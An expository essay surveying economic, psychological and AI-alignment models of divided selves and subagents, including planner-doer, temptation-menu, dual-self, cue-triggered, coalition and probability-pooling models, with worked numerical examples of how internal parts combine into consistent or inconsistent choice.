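Shefrin and Thaler's model has one planner and a separate doer for each period. The doer in period t chooses that period's consumption c_t and cares only about its own satisfaction, Z_t(c_t). The planner consumes nothing and has preferences V(Z₁, Z₂, …, Z_T) over the satisfaction of all the doers. Without restraint, the first doer would borrow against the person's entire future income and spend everything at once. The planner can prevent this with rules that limit what a doer can choose, or by raising a parameter, θ, that makes consumption less enjoyable. They suggest thinking of θ as guilt.

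Guilt also reduces the pleasure of the consumption that the planner allows. Suppose a doer gets 10 units of pleasure from a first slice of cake, 6 from a second and 3 from a third. It would eat all three, but the planner wants it to stop at two. Guilt of 4 per slice is enough to stop it, because the third slice would then bring −1. But the first two slices now bring 6 + 2 = 8 instead of 16. If there had been only two slices in the house, the doer would have enjoyed all 16. The model thus predicts that people will often want rules from outside, and Shefrin and Thaler cite Christmas clubs, savings schemes that for many years paid no interest. Rules have drawbacks too, because it is hard to specify every legitimate exception in advance.

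They compare the planner to a bank owner who hires someone to approve loans. The owner might trust his own judgement of an applicant, but an employee who doesn't share the profits may be careless, so the owner may make him follow a scoring formula. Shefrin (2025) calls the published 1981 version of this work the first formal economic model of individual choice with two systems. The model's planner has stable, coherent preferences throughout but does not fully control the person.

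### Preferences over menus

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, explain commitment without changing preferences and without a second decision-maker. Their agent chooses a menu in the morning and a meal from it at lunchtime. They assign each menu A the value

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where each maximum runs over everything on the menu. The number u(x) is the value of an item when it is the only one available, and v(x) measures how tempting it is. At lunchtime the agent chooses the item with the highest u + v. The amount by which the most tempting item's v exceeds the v of the item she chooses is her cost of self-control.

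Suppose a salad has u = 10 and v = 0, and a cake has u = 4 and v = 5:

- The salad alone is worth 10 + 0 − 0 = 10.
- The cake alone is worth 4 + 5 − 5 = 4.
- When both are on the menu, she chooses the salad, because its u + v is 10 and the cake's is 9. The cake is still the most tempting item, so the menu is worth 10 − 5 = 5.

She eats the same salad with or without the cake on the menu, but resisting the cake carries a self-control cost of 5. If the cake's v rises to 7, its u + v becomes 11 and she eats it. The menu is then worth 11 − 7 = 4, the same as the cake alone, because she exercises no self-control and so incurs no self-control cost.

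Gul and Pesendorfer prove that an agent's ranking of menus fits this formula exactly when it satisfies four axioms. Three of them adapt von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions to menus. The fourth, Set Betweenness, requires that if the agent likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then it likes the combined menu no more than A and no less than B. In the first version of the example, the combined menu's value of 5 lies between the separate menus' values of 10 and 4. An ordinary decision-maker would value the combined menu at 10, because she could ignore the cake.

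The agent's preferences do not change between morning and lunchtime, so she is dynamically consistent, even though she would pay to keep the cake off the menu. This requires counting salad with cake available as a different outcome from salad alone, which seems reasonable if resisting is unpleasant.

Set Betweenness is harder to defend as an axiom about every kind of temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer mention that temptation might accumulate. A dieter might cope with a menu of salad and cake, or of salad and ice cream, but find a menu of all three worse than either of those menus. The dieter's ranking of menus can still be complete and transitive, but Gul and Pesendorfer's model cannot represent it. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that Set Betweenness rules out plausible kinds of temptation.

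### A game that becomes one maximisation

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control*, return to two kinds of self. A patient long-run self cares about every period. Each period has its own short-run self, which chooses the action and cares only about pleasure in that period. Before the short-run self chooses, the long-run self can alter that self's preferences, at some loss of utility.

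This is a game between players with different aims, but Fudenberg and Levine show that under certain assumptions it reduces to a single maximisation. The short-run self doesn't think ahead, so the long-run self can predict how it will respond to any amount of control. For each possible action, she can work out which control would make the short-run self choose it with the least loss of utility. She then picks the action with the greatest benefit after subtracting that loss, and the short-run self enters her problem only through these losses.

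In the simplest case the price is proportional to the immediate pleasure she forgoes. Using the original numbers for the salad and the cake, and a price of 1 per unit, the salad is worth 10 − 5 = 5 and the cake is worth 4. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula gave the salad the same value when the cake was available. It can be rearranged as

U(A) = max { u(x) − [max v(y) − v(x)] }

which is the benefit of the item chosen minus the temptation forgone. The base version of Fudenberg and Levine's model satisfies Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms.

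A cost of self-control can also reproduce the reversal over the 60 and the 80. Suppose that the long-run self doesn't discount the future, and that forgoing a unit of immediate reward has a self-control cost of two thirds of a unit. Today neither reward is immediate, so the short-run self is indifferent and the long-run self can commit to the 80 with no self-control cost. On day 10, waiting means forgoing 60, which has a self-control cost of 40. The 80 is then worth only 40, so she takes the 60. More generally, she takes x now over y tomorrow whenever x > y − (2/3)x, which simplifies to x > 0.6y, the same rule that the woman with a present-bias factor of 0.6 follows.

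In *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) claim that their time-consistent model can produce all the behaviour that the β-δ model produces in finite settings, and that it also allows people to resist temptation.

Self-control may become harder as the temptation grows. Suppose resisting an immediate reward with expected value x lowers a person's utility by x²/100. A woman who can have 60 today or 80 next week will take the 60, because resisting it would lower her utility by 36, leaving only 44 from waiting. Now suppose she has only a 25 per cent chance of getting whichever reward she chooses. The immediate option is worth 15 on average, so resisting it lowers her utility by only 2.25. The later option is worth 20 − 2.25 = 17.75, so she waits. Giving both options the same chance of yielding nothing has reversed her preference, which violates the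 independence axiom.

Fudenberg and Levine, in *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs*, use convex costs to explain the Allais paradox, in which people choose a certain reward over a risky one with a higher expected value, but stop doing so when both are risky. Noor and Takeoka (2009), in *Uphill Self-Control*, add convex costs to Gul and Pesendorfer's theory by dropping the independence axiom and keeping the other three. Such an agent still maximises a single objective, but that objective is not an expected utility.

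### Mistakes triggered by cues

The agents in these models give in because doing so maximises something at that moment. Bernheim and Rangel (2002), however, argue in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* that some brain mechanisms affect behaviour independently of preferences. In their model, a cue such as the smell of smoke can put an addict into a hot mode, in which she takes the drug regardless of her preferences. Otherwise she is in a cold mode, in which she considers all the alternatives and their consequences, including how likely each alternative is to lead to the hot mode.

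Suppose a former smoker values an evening at a bar 5 units more than one at home, and a cigarette would do her 12 units of harm. At the bar she has a 50 per cent chance of meeting a cue that makes her smoke, and at home a 10 per cent chance. After subtracting the expected harm, the bar is worth 5 − 6 = −1 and home is worth −1.2, so she goes out. If the harm rises to 20, the bar is worth −5 and home −2, so she stays in, and her chance of smoking falls from 50 to 10 per cent.

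Someone looking at how much she smokes would conclude that she responds sensibly to the harm. But if she is already at the bar and a cue has triggered the hot mode, raising the harm to 200 does not change whether she smokes. Testing for this kind of mistake therefore requires changing the stakes after the cue has appeared, because changing them beforehand also lets the cold mode respond.

### Bargaining with later selves

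The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains self-control without assuming a planner or a long-run self. He starts from experiments showing that rewards lose effectiveness in proportion to their delay, and argues that people stabilise their preferences by predicting their own behaviour. Someone who sees today's choice as evidence about similar choices in the future has more to lose by giving in.

Suppose the woman with a present-bias factor of 0.6 has to choose every week between 60 immediately and 80 the next day. If she considers each choice alone, she takes the 60. But suppose she believes that whatever she does today, she will also do in the next two weeks. If she takes the 60 each time, the three rewards are worth 60 + 36 + 36 = 132 to her now. If she waits each time, they are worth 48 + 48 + 48 = 144. She therefore waits, even though her weights haven't changed.

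Today she would do best to take the 60 now and wait in the other two weeks, which is worth 60 + 48 + 48 = 156. Ainslie compares successive choices to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by defecting alone, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. The bargain holds only while she believes that one exception will lead to others. She has an incentive to look for exceptions that won't count, such as a birthday, and may protect herself against this with a rule that is too strict. In *A Selectionist Model of the Ego* (2006), Ainslie accepts that this kind of bargaining has compulsive side-effects and makes choice only partly consistent. He regards the ego as an emergent property of an internal marketplace.

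Shefrin and Thaler discuss an early version of this idea in which a dieter bets with himself that he will never eat doughnuts. One doughnut hardly affects his weight, so the bet works only if he thinks eating one will endanger the whole routine. In their view, that belief is correct only if restraint gets easier with practice and the habit breaks easily, and they think both are true of people.

Ainslie's account also allows self-control that takes little effort. *Willpower with and without effort* (Ainslie, 2021) distinguishes suppressing an impulse from resolve, which relies on bargaining over a series of choices. In the dual-self model, someone who refuses a tempting reward always loses some utility by exerting self-control. In Ainslie's account, someone with firm resolve may refuse such a reward easily because she no longer treats it as a separate choice.

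### One objective or two

Gul and Pesendorfer's formula can describe a person as having one ranking of menus, U, or as having two standards, u and v, and compromising by adding them. Neither description shows that anything in her brain corresponds to u or v. On the second description, she is consistent in the same way as the committee with fixed weights, while the woman with β = 0.6 has only one standard at any moment and still abandons her plans.

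The choice of model can affect what counts as good for a person, even when the models agree on what she will do. Suppose someone cancels her day-10 offer of 60, so that she has to wait for the 80. In the present-bias model, she gains 48 − 36 = 12 by today's standard and loses 60 − 48 = 12 by her day-10 standard. Strotz described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", and on that view it is hard to say whether the change benefits her. In the dual-self model, the change raises the value of her options from 60 to 80, and there is no later standard by which she loses. In the cue-triggered model, taking the 60 in the hot mode would be a mistake, and that choice would not count in favour of the 60.

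Other choices can distinguish the models. Suppose she will choose between 45 on day 10 and 80 on day 11. With β = 0.6 she will wait, because 0.6 × 80 = 48 is more than 45. With the equivalent cost of self-control she will also wait, because 80 − 30 = 50 is more than 45. The models differ in what guaranteed reward on day 11 she would accept in advance instead of having the choice. If she has present bias and is sophisticated, she knows that she will wait, so she won't accept less than 80. If she has a cost of self-control, she should accept 51, because it spares her the effort of refusing the 45.

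A low answer, such as 51, may mean that self-control is costly for her or that she is unsure whether she will resist. If she expected to give in six times out of seven, the choice would be worth (6 × 45 + 80)/7 = 50 to her, even if resisting cost nothing. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to let her keep the choice on many occasions and see what she does. Her low price probably reflects the cost of resisting if she almost always waits, and an accurate forecast if she usually takes the 45. If she keeps taking the 45 after the later reward rises from 80 to 800, a cue-triggered mistake becomes more plausible than a present bias of 0.6.

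Naive people need a different test, because they see no reason to pay for commitment. A woman who plans to wait for the 80 but always takes the 60 behaves like the impatient exponential discounter on day 10. Offering her a bet on day 0 about what she will do reveals the difference, because she will bet that she will wait and lose the bet.

Fudenberg and Levine cite experiments in which people found temptation harder to resist while keeping something else in mind. The menu was the same, so a theory based only on menus cannot explain the difference, and they argue that Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms need relaxing to accommodate it. They explain it as an increase in the long-run self's cost of controlling the short-run self, caused by the mental task. The experiments therefore seem to favour two selves, but once the game has been reduced to one maximisation, the explanation amounts to a single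 objective in which the cost of self-control rises with mental load. Showing that the two selves are more than a convenient way of writing that objective would require evidence of separate processes inside the person.

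## When several subsystems add up to one agent

Even if separate processes compete inside a person, her behaviour may be consistent, depending on the rule that turns their evaluations into one action. Some rules produce contradictory choices even when each subsystem is consistent, while others produce the choices a single maximiser would make.

### A majority that goes in circles

Suppose three subsystems evaluate a woman's plans for the evening, one by health, one by pleasure and one by cost. She can go to the gym (A), eat at a sushi restaurant (B) or heat up a frozen pizza (C).

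| Subsystem | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Health** | Gym | Sushi | Pizza |
| **Pleasure** | Sushi | Pizza | Gym |
| **Cost** | Pizza | Gym | Sushi |

Now suppose the woman chooses between any two options by a majority of her subsystems. The gym beats sushi on health and cost, sushi beats pizza on health and pleasure, and pizza beats the gym on pleasure and cost. Her preferences are therefore cyclic, which exposes her to a money pump, even though each subsystem has a complete and transitive ranking. If she compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, the third will win. A friend who knew this could determine how she spends her evening by choosing the order in which to mention the options.

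Kenneth May (1954), in *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns*, looked for this kind of cycle in individual people. He asked 62 students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. One candidate was the most intelligent, another the best looking and the third the richest, and their rankings on the three qualities formed the same pattern as the table above. Seventeen students chose in a cycle, and in every pair all seventeen chose the candidate who ranked higher on two of the three qualities.

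The totals weaken this as evidence of a vote among criteria. Thirty-nine students chose the most intelligent candidate over the best looking, 57 the best looking over the richest, and 33 the richest over the most intelligent. If every student had chosen at random with these frequencies, about 19 would have produced a cycle in the predicted direction and about one in the opposite direction. May's results fit a majority rule inside each student, but one round of choices can't rule out a good deal of randomness.

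### Adding up scores

The committee with fixed weights avoids cycles because it uses the size of each member's preference as well as its direction. Suppose the subsystems give these scores:

| | Gym | Sushi | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Health** | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| **Pleasure** | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| **Cost** | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | 18 | 16 | 15 |

Two of the three subsystems still favour pizza over the gym, but only by 5 and 2 points, while health favours the gym by 10. If the weight on pleasure doubles in the evening, the totals become 18, 26 and 20, and she drops the gym for sushi, much as the dieter drops her plan.

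The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, showed when a group has to use a sum of this kind. His theorem has three conditions:

- Each member's preferences between gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the members agree on the probabilities.
- The group's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
- Whenever every member is indifferent between two gambles, the group is indifferent too.

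The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant. To see why, suppose one option gives Ann 10 and Bob nothing, another gives Bob 10 and Ann nothing, and a compromise gives each of them 5. Tossing a fair coin between the two extremes also gives each of them 5 on average. Ann and Bob are both indifferent between the coin toss and the compromise, so the group must be too. The group's utility from the compromise is therefore exactly halfway between its utilities from the two extremes, with nothing added for fairness.

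The theorem doesn't determine the weights. We could double all of the pleasure subsystem's scores without changing any choice it would make on its own, but this would change the woman's choice from the gym to sushi. Something outside the three subsystems has to settle how their scores compare. The theorem also assumes that the group satisfies the axioms, so it cannot explain why a collection of subsystems would come to satisfy them.

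### A committee in which anyone can object

A group can also avoid cycles without adding anything up, by acting only when nobody objects. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a committee of two choosing a pizza. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. They swap their current pizza for another only if at least one member gains and neither loses.

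If the committee starts with plain cheese, it will accept pepperoni. If someone then offers mushroom in exchange, the pepperoni member objects and the committee keeps the pepperoni. If the offers come in the opposite order, it ends up with mushroom, so its choice depends on its history. Its preferences are incomplete in the same way as those of the person with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, because a small discount on the other pizza doesn't persuade it to swap. It would, however, exchange either pizza for one with both toppings.

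This committee never accepts a swap that makes a member worse off, so if its members value money, no series of swaps can return it to its original pizza with less money. Its choices don't break the rule against cycles, even though no ordinary utility function describes them.

Wentworth shows that a large enough committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. He also extends the result to preferences that depend on the past. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston if she has come from Washington, but Boston to New York if she has come from Philadelphia. We can treat "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" as different states, and look for a committee whose members rank the full list of states. Since human behaviour often depends on its history, Wentworth suggests that a committee may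 describe a person better than a single utility function.

This result concerns how a system's choices can be described. A single system that lacks a preference between pepperoni and mushroom would make the same choices as the committee.

### Contracts between the members

Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such a committee would last. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which he wrote with a co-author, argues that the members can usually do better by agreeing to act as one maximiser. The example has two people, David and John, who share a pizza and can each veto a change. They value three of the toppings as follows:

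| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **David** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **John** | 2 | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John will veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David will veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose each scores his favourite topping 3, his second choice 2 and his last choice 1. On half the days they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on the other half they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. With both vetoes, they never swap, so David averages 2 and John averages 1.5. If they both give up these vetoes, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, so David averages 2.5 and John averages 2.

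The bargain needs adjusting if one kind of offer is more common. Suppose that on three days out of four, John and David have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. David averages 2.5 with both vetoes but only 2.25 without them, so he will refuse to sign. The essay's solution is to draw lots when they sign the contract. John certainly gives up his veto, and David has a one-in-three chance of giving up his. On average, they then eat as much anchovy as they did with both vetoes, and pepperoni replaces all of the mushroom. David's average rises to 2.75, and John's from 1.25 to 1.5.

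Whatever the result of the draw, a utility function can now describe the pair's choices between the three pizzas. It ranks either pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third, or pepperoni and anchovy equal first. The same method works whenever a group prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and a third. *Why Not Subagents?* concludes that a group with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them.

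The argument requires David and John to agree about which offers are likely, because otherwise there may be no lottery that suits them both. Its basic form also assumes that they ignore the future when considering a swap but think carefully about it when signing the contract. The essay acknowledges that this combination is odd, though it could describe a short-sighted system with a far-sighted designer.

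Thornley replied that David and John don't need a contract if they know that an offer of anchovy for mushroom will lead to an offer of pepperoni for anchovy. They both want to get from mushroom to pepperoni, so they can accept both offers, and their preferences can stay incomplete. If they can't foresee the second offer, they won't notice that they have missed the pepperoni, so they have no reason to change. This reply works well when the second offer immediately follows the first. It is weaker when the offers come on separate days, as in the example above, because John has to eat anchovy today in return for pepperoni on another day, and he needs some assurance that David won't use his veto then.

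### Bids inside a human mind

Unanimity seems too strict as a description of people, who often act while part of them objects. In Kaj Sotala's account, *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (2019), some subsystems have more influence than others. He calls a person's behaviour coherent if she switches to a better strategy for achieving her goals when she learns of one. Someone who does her chores in an inefficient order passes this test if she changes the order when a friend points out a better one. This standard differs from consistency, since she would fail it if she kept to the same inefficient order every day after being told.

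In Sotala's model, subsystems send bids for or against an action to the basal ganglia, a group of brain structures involved in selecting actions. A strong bid suppresses its competitors until one action wins. A bid's strength depends on how much the subsystem's concern matters in the situation. His example is a diner at Jurassic Park whose hunger outbids other concerns until two velociraptors come in through the window.

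The model can also describe a change of habit. Suppose a person's boredom triggers a bid of 6 for looking at her phone and a bid of 2 for letting her mind wander. If she notices what she is about to do, a subsystem concerned with her long-term goals adds 5 to the lower bid, and she leaves the phone alone. If she doesn't notice, she picks it up. With enough practice, the bid for letting her mind wander might rise to 7 and win without the added 5.

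Sotala adds "protectors", a term from Internal Family Systems therapy. These are subsystems with heavily weighted bids that keep a person away from situations that once went very badly. He imagines Eric, who learned as a child that it was unsafe to disagree with people and therefore says yes to every request. As an adult, Eric takes on too much, so he starts avoiding people who might ask him for things. When that isn't enough, he becomes exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for breaking his promises. Each new protector reduces a problem that the earlier ones caused, and the result is clumsy but sometimes workable.

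According to Sotala, people change their behaviour when the mind as a whole considers the change likely enough to be an improvement, no heavily weighted subsystem blocks it, and they have enough slack in their lives to try it. Akrasia, or acting against one's own judgement, is a disagreement between subsystems. If a person thinks she should put her phone away but keeps using it, her mind as a whole hasn't decided that she should, because some of her subsystems remain unconvinced.

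He compares this process to an implicit calculation of expected utility. The comparison is reasonable as long as the weights change only in response to new information, such as the arrival of a velociraptor, and not with the time of day. However, it is too easy to explain a failure by inventing a protector. Eric may be exhausted because he has too much work. Sotala's account would gain support if the exhaustion lifted once Eric felt safe refusing requests, with his workload unchanged.

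Sotala quotes a story by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky that illustrates how little one subsystem may be able to influence another. Minsky was getting sleepy while working on a problem, so he imagined that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it, and his anger kept him awake. Minsky suggests that evolution removed more direct ways for one subsystem to control another because a person whose desire to work could switch off sleep would soon wear out her body. He also observes that people often fail to keep the bargains they make with themselves.

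### Coalitions that don't merge

The same difficulty with keeping bargains arises in *Coalitional agency* (2024), where the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes that agents are coalitions of their goals. He presents the idea as speculative and builds it on three assumptions. The first is that a goal can behave like a subagent that understands its situation and protects its own interests. The second is that the agent also has a goal of making its goals simpler and more systematic, and this goal must bargain with the others. The third is that outside incentives affect each goal's bargaining strength but do not dominate the agent's behaviour.

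On this account, a goal can still influence an agent that has outgrown it, if the agent once made a lasting commitment to it. Ngo says his own childhood goals still affect what he does. He also compares an agent to the United States, which began as a coalition of states and has since had to balance their rights against the benefits of central power.

One objection is that efficient coalitions become a single maximiser. Suppose a couple, Ann and Bob, are choosing a holiday and a kitchen. Ann gains 5 from her preferred holiday and 1 from her preferred kitchen, while Bob gains 1 from his preferred holiday and 5 from his preferred kitchen. If Bob chooses the holiday and Ann chooses the kitchen, each gets 1. If they maximise the sum of their scores, Ann chooses the holiday, Bob chooses the kitchen, and each gets 5. More generally, if they can use lotteries and their arrangement doesn't maximise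 any weighted sum of their utilities, some other arrangement would be better for both. It therefore seems that rational members would want to merge.

Ngo replies that an arrangement can be efficient on paper even if its members could not safely set it up. To merge fully, Ann and Bob would have to give all their decisions to a single chooser who promised to consider them both. If Bob became that chooser, Ann could not make him keep the promise. They would also have to report how much they care about each decision, and both have a reason to exaggerate. Countries put up with wasteful competition between political parties for similar reasons.

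Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing a cake, and each values cake in exact proportion to how much they get. If they merge into one agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, it will give the whole cake to whoever has more weight. With equal weights, it doesn't care who gets the cake, so a tiny difference in how easy they are to serve would decide the matter. They could toss a coin for the cake, which gives each of them half on average, but the loser will then want to back out. If Ann cuts the cake and Bob chooses a piece, neither has to trust the other. Ngo thinks coalitions will often prefer procedures like this, and he is sympathetic to Scott Garrabrant's view that rational agents needn't satisfy the independence axiom when they bargain.

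The objection seems right about coalitions whose members can check one another's interests and enforce an agreement, while Ngo's reply seems right about other coalitions. The subsystems in one person share a body, which gives them some common interests, but nobody enforces their agreements from outside. Ngo tentatively answers that a person who breaks her past commitments gives her future self no reason to keep the ones she makes now. This resembles Ainslie's bargaining between successive selves and is just as vulnerable to exceptions.

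He accepts that a coalition may become a single maximiser if the goal of making everything systematic has an overwhelmingly strong bargaining position. He doesn't think greater intelligence necessarily leads to this, since a more capable agent can satisfy its old goals with fewer resources and will find more bargains that benefit all of them.

### When pooling can benefit every member

We can also compare how a member does in a group with how it would do if it controlled the behaviour alone, rather than comparing one agreement with another. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when every member does better in the group. They represent each member as a set of probabilities over possible outcomes, and assume that an outcome's value to a member is the logarithm of the probability the member gives it. A member gains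 from joining if its average value is higher when the group acts than when the member acts alone.

Lee and his co-authors consider two ways of combining the members' probabilities. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of them. Logarithmic pooling takes a weighted average of their logarithms, converts the results back into probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Like Harsanyi's method, logarithmic pooling uses a fixed weighted sum, but the sum determines how likely each outcome is rather than just which one is best. They prefer it partly because language models produce probabilities from scores in a similar way.

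Suppose one subsystem would take a walk on 90 per cent of evenings, watch a film on 9 per cent and have a nap on 1 per cent. Another would walk just as often but nap on 9 per cent and watch a film on 1 per cent. With equal weights, logarithmic pooling multiplies the two probabilities for each outcome and takes the square root, which gives 0.90 for the walk and 0.03 for each of the others. Dividing these values by their sum, 0.96, gives a probability of 93.75 per cent for the walk and 3.125 per cent each for the film and the nap.

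On its own, the subsystem that leans towards films has an average value of

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.09 ln 0.09 + 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ −0.358

In the pool its average rises to about −0.318, and the subsystem that leans towards naps gains the same amount. Both gain because the pool chooses the walk more often than either would alone. Linear pooling would choose the walk on 90 per cent of evenings and each of the other options on 5 per cent, which would lower both averages to about −0.445.

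Lee and colleagues prove that logarithmic pooling can make every member strictly better off when there are at least three possible outcomes, though only for suitable members. This is impossible with two outcomes. If the choice is between walking and napping, the pool's probability of a walk always lies between the members' own probabilities. When both favour the walk, the one that favours it more loses, and when they favour different things, both lose. Linear pooling can't benefit every member however many outcomes there are. It amounts to picking at random which member acts, so each member sometimes gets another's behaviour instead of its own.

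They also prove that for some groups, no choice of weights benefits every member. Even when a member gains, one of its own parts may lose. For example, joining a group project might serve someone's wish to get on in life but not the wish for sleep that is part of it.

These theorems assume that there are finitely many outcomes and that no member rules any of them out. They cover a single decision, not whether a group would stay together over time. The assumption about value is the most questionable, because an outcome can be likely without being good. In the example, joining the pool lowers the chance of a film from 9 per cent to about 3 for the subsystem that leans towards films. If that subsystem walks mostly out of habit and cares only about films, joining harms it.

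One of their results makes it harder to identify subsystems from behaviour. Any set of probabilities over a finite list, with none equal to zero, can come from a logarithmic pool of two, ten or a hundred distinct members. Someone's choices can therefore always be described as a pool of subagents, even if she has no such parts.

### Whether the parts have goals

The psychologist Gordon Foxall denies that the parts of a person have goals at all. His *Metacognitive Control of Categorial Neurobehavioral Decision Systems* (2016) describes reading the television listings at breakfast, vowing not to watch anything and then watching in the evening. The economist Don Ross has modelled such a person as a series of agents with different utility functions. Foxall accepts that this can be a useful device, but argues that there is only one person, whose preferences change in the evening because different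 rewards are within reach.

He argues that if the morning and evening selves were different people, the resolution made at breakfast would not bind the evening self. There would be no inner conflict, just two people with different tastes. This is a good argument against dividing a life into a succession of separate people, but it is less effective against the idea that several evaluations operate in the same brain at once.

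Foxall also argues that beliefs and desires belong to the whole person. In his view, brain systems may push a person's behaviour in different directions, but they do not want anything. He says a person has only one utility function at a time because she can do only one thing at a time. That does not follow, because Ann and Bob can choose only one holiday together and still have different preferences about it. Foxall treats the utility function as the outcome of the person's behaviour, so by his definition a part of the person could not have one.

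He still needs something to settle the conflict between impulsive and deliberate tendencies. He assigns this job to a "Reflective Mind", a level of thought that considers possible futures and decides between the two. But if someone decides at breakfast not to watch television that night and then watches it anyway, either the Reflective Mind's standard changed during the day or it failed to control what the person did. These are the same two explanations we started with for the dieter.

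Foxall's opponents can appeal to Dennett, whose view Foxall explicitly rejects. They can apply Dennett's predictive test for beliefs and desires to part of a person as much as to the whole. A reader of *Why Subagents?* made the same point, commenting that subagents are agents only to the extent that describing them as agents makes sense.

Describing a person as a pool of subagents is useful only if it predicts something new, since one can always find a pool that fits past behaviour. Suppose a woman who checks social media whenever she is bored leaves her phone at home. Calling the habit an agent adds nothing if she just reaches into her empty pocket, but if she borrows a laptop to look at the same site, something in her is pursuing an outcome in a new way.

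When a person seems to act against her own goals, a separate subagent may not be responsible. Some people admit to buying a pizza in a hurry so that they won't have time to remember that they are saving money. The hurrying may be a simple association, because it has led to pizza before. Or the whole person may have planned it while she was hungry, using the same intelligence she uses to draw up her budget. In that case she has one planner that pursues different goals at different times, and comparing its behaviour at those times makes it look like two agents.

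## Models and simulations that compare unified and divided agents

A woman who hurries to buy a pizza before she remembers her budget may seem divided but have only one planner. Separate subsystems would still make sense if they made an agent better at something. Researchers have tested this idea with mathematical models and simulations that compare divided agents with unified ones. The divided agents often have more offspring, make better decisions with limited effort or keep their needs better satisfied, but none of these is the same as choosing consistently.

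### Conflict in a system built for one purpose

In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) analysed decision-making structures mathematically. They found that, under natural physiological limits, the best possible system can contain "selfish" agents that conflict with one another, even if the whole system has a single purpose. Natural selection therefore need not remove internal conflict, although such conflict looks wasteful, and its presence in an animal doesn't show that selection acted on the animal's parts separately.

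A small example shows how a limit on computation can have this effect. Suppose an animal finds food near a predator. The food's value is 2 or 6, the danger is 1 or 5, and the four combinations are equally common. The animal gets the food's value minus the danger if it approaches, as the table shows, and 0 if it stays away.

| | Danger 1 | Danger 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Food 2** | 1 | −3 |
| **Food 6** | 5 | 1 |

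The best policy is to approach except when the food is 2 and the danger is 5, which gives an average of 1.75. But suppose no part of the animal's brain can take in both food and danger. A part that registers only food can average at most 1.5, by approaching only the larger meals. A part that registers only danger also averages 1.5, by approaching only when the danger is small.

Now suppose both parts act at once. One pushes the animal towards the food with a strength equal to the food's value, the other pushes it away with a strength equal to the danger, and the animal follows the stronger push. It approaches in exactly the right cases and averages 1.75. The two parts conflict, because the food part pushes forward even when the food is 2 and the danger is 5, but removing either would make the animal worse off. If one part could take in both numbers, it would do the subtraction itself and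 the conflict would serve no purpose.

The animal also behaves consistently. It approaches whenever food minus danger is above zero, so an observer could describe its behaviour with one utility function, as with the committee that uses fixed weights.

Limited time may have a similar effect. *Selection processes for subagents*, a forum post that offers only "rough thoughts", describes an animal facing a predator whose strength and speed it doesn't yet know. Working out how to fight and how to flee takes time, so separate parts of the brain might prepare the two plans in parallel until the animal knows which one it needs. With more time, the animal could use a single planner for both.

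A reader's comment on the post suggests that limits on attention can also produce conflicting preferences. A future state of the world is too complicated to hold in mind, so people evaluate thoughts about some aspect of it. For example, a woman may find a holiday attractive when she thinks about the beach and unattractive when she thinks about the flight. The animal's two pushes occur together, so it can weigh them against each other. If the woman has her two thoughts on different days, she may book the holiday and then cancel it.

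### Specialists and coordinators

Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, define a limit on computation precisely. Each unit in their model begins with a habit, which is a set of probabilities for taking each action before it observes the situation. It then adjusts those probabilities to suit the situation, but the average size of the adjustment has an upper limit. The unit maximises expected utility within that limit. If q(a) is the habitual probability of action a, and U(a, w) is the action's utility in situation w, the best policy for the unit is

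P(a | w) = q(a) × exp[βU(a, w)] / Z(w)

where Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β depends on how much information the unit can process. If β is zero, the unit follows its habit whatever happens, and as β grows, it comes closer to always taking the best action.

Suppose the unit has no habitual preference between two actions, one of which is worth 1 more than the other. With β at about 1.39, it takes the better action four times in five. A maximiser that sometimes takes the worse action may therefore be doing as well as its limits allow.

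Combining several limited units can raise performance. Suppose four situations are equally common and each requires a different action. Always responding correctly takes 2 bits of information per decision, because each bit halves the number of possibilities. A unit limited to 1 bit can respond correctly at most about 81 per cent of the time. Now suppose a coordinator and two specialists are each limited to 1 bit, and each specialist handles a different pair of situations. The coordinator identifies the pair and selects its specialist, which then identifies the situation, so together they always respond correctly.

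Gottwald and Braun calculated the best performance of different arrangements and found that, for a wide range of objectives and limits, specialists under coordinating units generally outperform other structures. This result depends on the limit applying to each unit separately. In the example, the three units together can process more information than one of them, and a single unit with a limit of 2 bits would also always be right. The specialists handle different situations, but all the units serve the same utility function, so the model supports dividing work between units without showing whether their aims should differ.

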